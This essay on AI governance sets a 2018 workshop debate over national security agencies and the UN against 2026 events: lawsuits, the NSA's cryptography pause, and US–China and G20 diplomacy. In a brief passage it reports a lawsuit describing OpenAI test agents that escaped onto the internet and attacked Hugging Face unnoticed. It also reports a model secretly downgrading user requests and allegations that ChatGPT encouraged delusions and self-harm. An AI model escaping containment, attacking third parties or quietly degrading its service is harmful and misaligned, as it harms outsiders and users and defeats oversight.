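Some people in the industry chose lobbying. Leading the Future, a political fundraising group set up to discourage AI regulation, began with more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. It then faced voters who wanted regulation. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the group received no new donations in the quarter before the November elections, while groups favouring AI safety had become major funders.

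Public pressure seems to work best when a company's users notice a problem that is easy to fix. In June 2026, users learned that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was downgrading some requests without telling them. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how quickly the company backed down. Anthropic apologised and called the hidden safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

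People may need the courts when a company harms outsiders, or harms its users in ways they can't see. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, following Florida's suit in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states' main charge is that the company called its products safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. The states allege that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also say OpenAI broke a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. The company replies that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

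California filed its own suit on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of putting growth and speed ahead of safety, as The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. The suit concerns a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it.

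No court has yet upheld the states' allegations, but if they are true, they count heavily against the proposition. OpenAI had commercial reasons to protect its reputation with parents and to keep its agents contained, and according to the states, these reasons weren't enough.

The lawsuits offer some of the recourse that Leung couldn't find in 2018. Voters in all eight states and in California elect their attorneys general, so the suits also add a little of the democratic control that her last questioner found lacking. But they come after the harm, and the states have to prove their case. One proposal is strict liability, which would make AI companies pay for harm even if nobody could show they were careless. Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction* that it might not work and could hold back open-source AI. Strict liability also wouldn't help much with a disaster that cost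 more than the company responsible could pay.

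## National security agencies and international institutions

In their 2018 workshop, Leung and Baum asked whether people working on AI strategy (how to steer the arrival of advanced AI towards a good outcome) should spend time on US national security agencies and on international institutions such as the United Nations. These public bodies might act earlier than a court or reach further.

Baum worked on nuclear weapons policy and often visited Washington. Leung was pessimistic about international institutions, although she had spent much of her academic life in global governance, a field she described as fundamentally optimistic about them.

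### Whether to talk to the security agencies

Baum began with the usual argument against talking to these agencies, which is that when a researcher tells an official that AI could take over the world and kill everyone, the official hears only that AI could take over the world. He was skeptical of this worry because officials had already heard the idea, which had been in the news for years, partly thanks to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Most of them thought it was improbable or too far off to plan for, and he feared they would dismiss him too if he brought it up.

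He preferred to tell them that AI can act unpredictably and cause unintended harm. This is already true of self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, and he thought this message was unlikely to push anyone in a bad direction.

Leung wanted much more caution with national security agencies. She disagreed with people who think that telling the agencies about advanced AI is harmless because they could never build or take control of it. She thought the agencies were more competent than that, and that it was safer to assume so in any case. She also knew of many cases in which defence officials had treated new information as a way to gain a military advantage, and of none in which they had taken a long-term risk seriously.

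Her argument depends on both claims, because an incompetent agency can't do much with a warning it misreads, and a competent agency that understood the warning would be a useful ally.

Baum replied that people in the agencies vary in technical skill, ideology and interest in the subject, so he recommended getting to know them before giving them any sensitive message. He gave AI and nuclear weapons as an example of a topic for productive conversation, where officials are already used to thinking about unlikely disasters. He said the new American stealth bomber would be able to fly without a crew, but he expected the military to keep a human on board for nuclear missions in case something went wrong. People who plan this way don't need much persuading that AI might not do what they want.

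The example is good, but it doesn't fully answer Leung. Officials may be very careful about letting AI control existing weapons and still want to be the first to build a more powerful AI.

Leung's position became less clear when an audience member asked how to reach thoughtful officials without also reaching belligerent ones. She said belligerent officials would just ignore a warning about risk, and that nobody could do anything actively bad with it. But she had just argued that such officials hear warnings as news of an advantage. Perhaps she meant that it is safe to describe a risk but not a capability, although it is hard to explain why a system would be dangerous without saying that it would be powerful. She was more convincing when she doubted that outsiders could pick the right listeners, or that a message would get through the hierarchy to the people who make decisions.

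When asked, however, she favoured publishing measurements of AI progress, including figures on algorithms, hardware and spending, even though the agencies would also see them. She thought producing the figures would require researchers to decide what was worth measuring, and the results would show when progress had passed a point that called for a change of strategy. She also doubted that anyone could prevent publication, and thought the agencies could collect the numbers themselves. Baum agreed that the agencies could do this, but was more concerned about how they would interpret the numbers.

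### The pause in cryptography research

In late 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government, became closely involved with the leading labs. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government. The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers were unaffected.

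The companies did not mention a pause, but two anonymous sources in a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), say that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The sources say Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's stopped in November. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) says it is unclear whether every lab complied.

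Leung seems to have been right about competence, at least at the NSA. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to probe top models for dangerous abilities. He also reports that it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down.

Whether she was right about motives is harder to judge. On 2 December the government publicly urged everyone to move to stronger encryption, as an agency concerned about the public's security would. But the Reuters sources say the NSA is also considering a rule that would let it see any significant AI-backed code-breaking result first. Such a rule could give defenders time to fix a weakness before criminals learn of it, but it could also give the NSA time to exploit the weakness, and outsiders would have trouble telling which purpose the rule was serving.

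The episode also supports Baum's advice. The labs brought the NSA a specific problem in its own field, and the agency took them seriously without anyone having to convince it about superintelligence.

Whether the pause is wise depends largely on what China could do alone. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the labs' work. A pause leaves less to steal, but it does little to stop Chinese researchers from finding the same weaknesses themselves. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of the Reuters sources says Anthropic has lost nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

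### Why Leung doubted the United Nations

Leung's first criticism of the UN and similar bodies was that they are organized around states. She thought the most important actors in AI were probably large firms and the military and security parts of government. Firms have no seat at the UN, and the officials who represent a country there don't usually come from its security agencies. An audience member added that these officials may not know what their countries' security agencies are working on, which would make it hard for them to monitor an agreement.

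Leung also criticized the record of UN institutions. She thought they had been "okay" at building norms and setting standards, but that much of the cooperation AI would need went beyond this. She was more hopeful about the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose technical standards spread across industries. But ISO isn't part of the UN, so it is better evidence for specialist bodies than for the UN. Its members are national standards bodies, and firms follow its standards voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them to.

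Finally, she thought these institutions were far too slow. She expected direct arrangements between actors, and small clubs in particular, to be quicker.

Baum accepted much of this. He said the UN seldom achieves very much because a lot of its work depends on consensus among some 200 countries. The General Assembly can in fact pass resolutions by majority vote, but most of these aren't binding, and a treaty binds only the countries that join it.

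A small group of countries can reach an agreement more easily than a large one. If each country independently had a 95% chance of accepting a draft, the chance that all of them would accept is about 60% for ten countries (0.95¹⁰) and about 1 in 28,500 for 200 countries (0.95²⁰⁰). Real countries persuade, pay and imitate one another, so a large group's chances are much better than in this example. However, a small group's agreement leaves all other countries free to do as they like.

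Baum argued that the UN is unusually good at bringing countries together to talk. It may not be able to dictate what they agree on or hold them to it, but he thought that informal conversations and norms often produce cooperation without enforcement. Leung asked for his best example of such a conversation leading states to do something they wouldn't have done otherwise. He didn't have one ready, and an audience member suggested the Montreal Protocol.

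### The ozone and climate treaties

The audience member described the Montreal Protocol as a treaty to reduce greenhouse gases that destroy the ozone layer, which confuses ozone depletion with global warming. The 1987 treaty restricts chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then used in refrigerators and spray cans. Many of these chemicals also warm the planet, but countries restricted them to protect the ozone layer. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol addressed greenhouse gases such as carbon dioxide.

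Leung used the two treaties to show how cooperation varies in difficulty. She put Montreal at the easy end because states had clear reasons to stop the harm and almost no reason to keep making the chemicals. Kyoto was harder because states had strong reasons to limit climate change but also strong reasons to keep burning fuel, and too few people believed that action was important.

Leung considered AI one of the harder cases for international cooperation because it has many profitable uses, companies want it as much as countries do, and some people don't believe it poses any danger. She called cooperation on it through international institutions "astronomically bloody hard". She thought an agreement would need fewer actors, aligned incentives and clearer binding mechanisms to have any chance.

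Leung's ranking of the two treaties is right, but she made the Montreal Protocol sound too easy. CFCs were profitable, and some European governments with large chemical industries resisted deep cuts. China and India stayed out until the members agreed in 1990 to help developing countries pay for the change. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that hadn't joined. The negotiators thus created some of the incentives that Leung thought were there from the start, and they did so in talks convened by the UN Environment Programme. This makes Montreal a better example for Baum than he seems to have realised.

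Leung also said that the Kyoto Protocol fell far short of its stated goals, but the countries that remained bound by its 2008–2012 targets met them as a group, helped by the collapse of Eastern European industry after 1990. The treaty failed mainly because it left out so much of the world's emissions. The United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew, and China and other developing countries had no binding targets, so global emissions kept rising.

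Kyoto is an awkward case for Leung's preference for small groups, because it set binding targets for fewer than forty countries and so was already something of a club. A small club can agree more easily, but its agreement won't achieve much unless the members include the actors who cause most of the problem.

### What an agreement would restrict

Baum thought the difficulty of an agreement depended on which AI it covered. He saw no chance of a treaty to stop all AI development, and didn't want one, since much of AI is beneficial. He wanted to restrict only the kinds that could cause a catastrophe. He regarded where these would come from as a question more for computer scientists than for diplomats. If they come from a separate branch of research, a treaty can leave the rest of the industry alone, but if mainstream AI leads to them, the treaty has to restrict something that almost everyone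 profits from.

Leung doubted that anyone could separate the two, because she saw no clear technical line between peaceful and military applications. Baum answered that he had a different distinction in mind, and Leung suggested "good versus bad." They ran out of time before either could say how to draw that distinction.

The cryptography findings suggest that Leung was right about the technology. A model good enough at mathematics to help design a secure code may also be able to break one. But the NSA reportedly asked the labs to pause a line of research, not to stop building models, and OpenAI and Anthropic say they are adding safeguards against using their models to develop new attacks. So it may be possible to restrict a dangerous use without separating out the technology behind it, as long as a few companies control access to the best models.

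Another audience member suggested that states might agree among themselves to oversee private companies, starting with rules weak enough for the companies to tolerate. Leung liked the idea but expected multinational technology firms to hate it and to threaten things that states care about.

An AI researcher at a multinational firm then told her that state rules already had more effect than she might realise. The researcher said developed countries had agreed decades earlier to keep certain encryption technology to themselves, so colleagues in India couldn't see some of the company's code. These were probably export controls coordinated since 1996 under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has no enforcement powers and relies on each member to apply the controls through national law. This is probably the workshop's best evidence for small groups, although the group consists of states and its rules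 reach companies only because states can legislate.

### Leung's view in 2019

On the Future of Life Institute podcast the following year, Leung sounded a little closer to Baum. She still thought UN discussions of AI contained "a lot of noise and very little signal". But she said her field's aversion to slow and frustrating institutions was "plausibly a mistake", because governance would happen with or without the field and early norms are hard to remove. She made a tentative case for engaging more with international talks on autonomous weapons for the same reason, and because the talks would give countries practice in coordinating.

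She also objected to the popular claim that the United States and China are in an AI race. She considered it poorly justified and worried that people who believe it will think safety means sacrificing their competitive advantage. She said arms control faced a real obstacle because nobody could verify what an AI system was designed to do, though she thought technical safety research might make verification easier.

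### Diplomacy in 2025 and 2026

The international network of AI safety institutes comes closest to the exception Leung made for technical standards. It dates from 2024 and has ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, but not China. Its members compare methods for testing advanced AI and completed their first best-practice guidance in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

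Even with only ten members, the network has found it hard to agree on some things. In July 2025, after Britain and the United States had rebranded their own institutes, some members blocked a proposal to rename the network (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*). That December, the members replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in its name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science", and Britain became coordinator (British government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). In February 2026, the American member promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (NIST, 2026). The network shows that a small group can produce shared technical guidance, but not that it can get its members to accept limits on what they build.

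The smallest group that could matter is the United States and China. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes AI as a major subject of Xi Jinping's three-day visit to the White House in September 2026. The United States then announced regular talks and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026).

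Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Talks between two governments fit Leung's preference for few actors, but they have not yet produced the binding commitments she also asked for. The incident channel may be more useful than the guardrails, because each side can benefit from it without verifying anything about the other's models.

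Having few actors doesn't guarantee a deal either. Hiscott and Hendrycks also report that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. The two companies didn't reach an agreement, even though no one else was involved and they didn't need any government's consent.

Larger groups have mostly issued statements. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body. In November, the governments behind the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) agreed that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, a position compatible with both Leung's and Baum's views in 2018.

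Britain's proposal is more specific. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that countries must agree that humans will always retain control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office (2026) describes this principle as urgent in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham quoted a letter from AISI warning that AI companies now use AI to build their next models (transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

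The G20 is much smaller than the UN and includes the two countries that matter most, so it is a reasonable compromise between Leung's small group and Baum's large one. But it cannot enforce its members' agreements, and the compact is still only a proposal.

A weak agreement can still be a useful start. The Montreal Protocol grew out of a 1985 convention that required no cuts, only cooperation on research and monitoring. But the less effective Kyoto Protocol also grew out of a convention without binding cuts, so a statement of principle is weak evidence of what will follow. Waiting for a stronger agreement could also delay legislation in Britain, where the government intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports.
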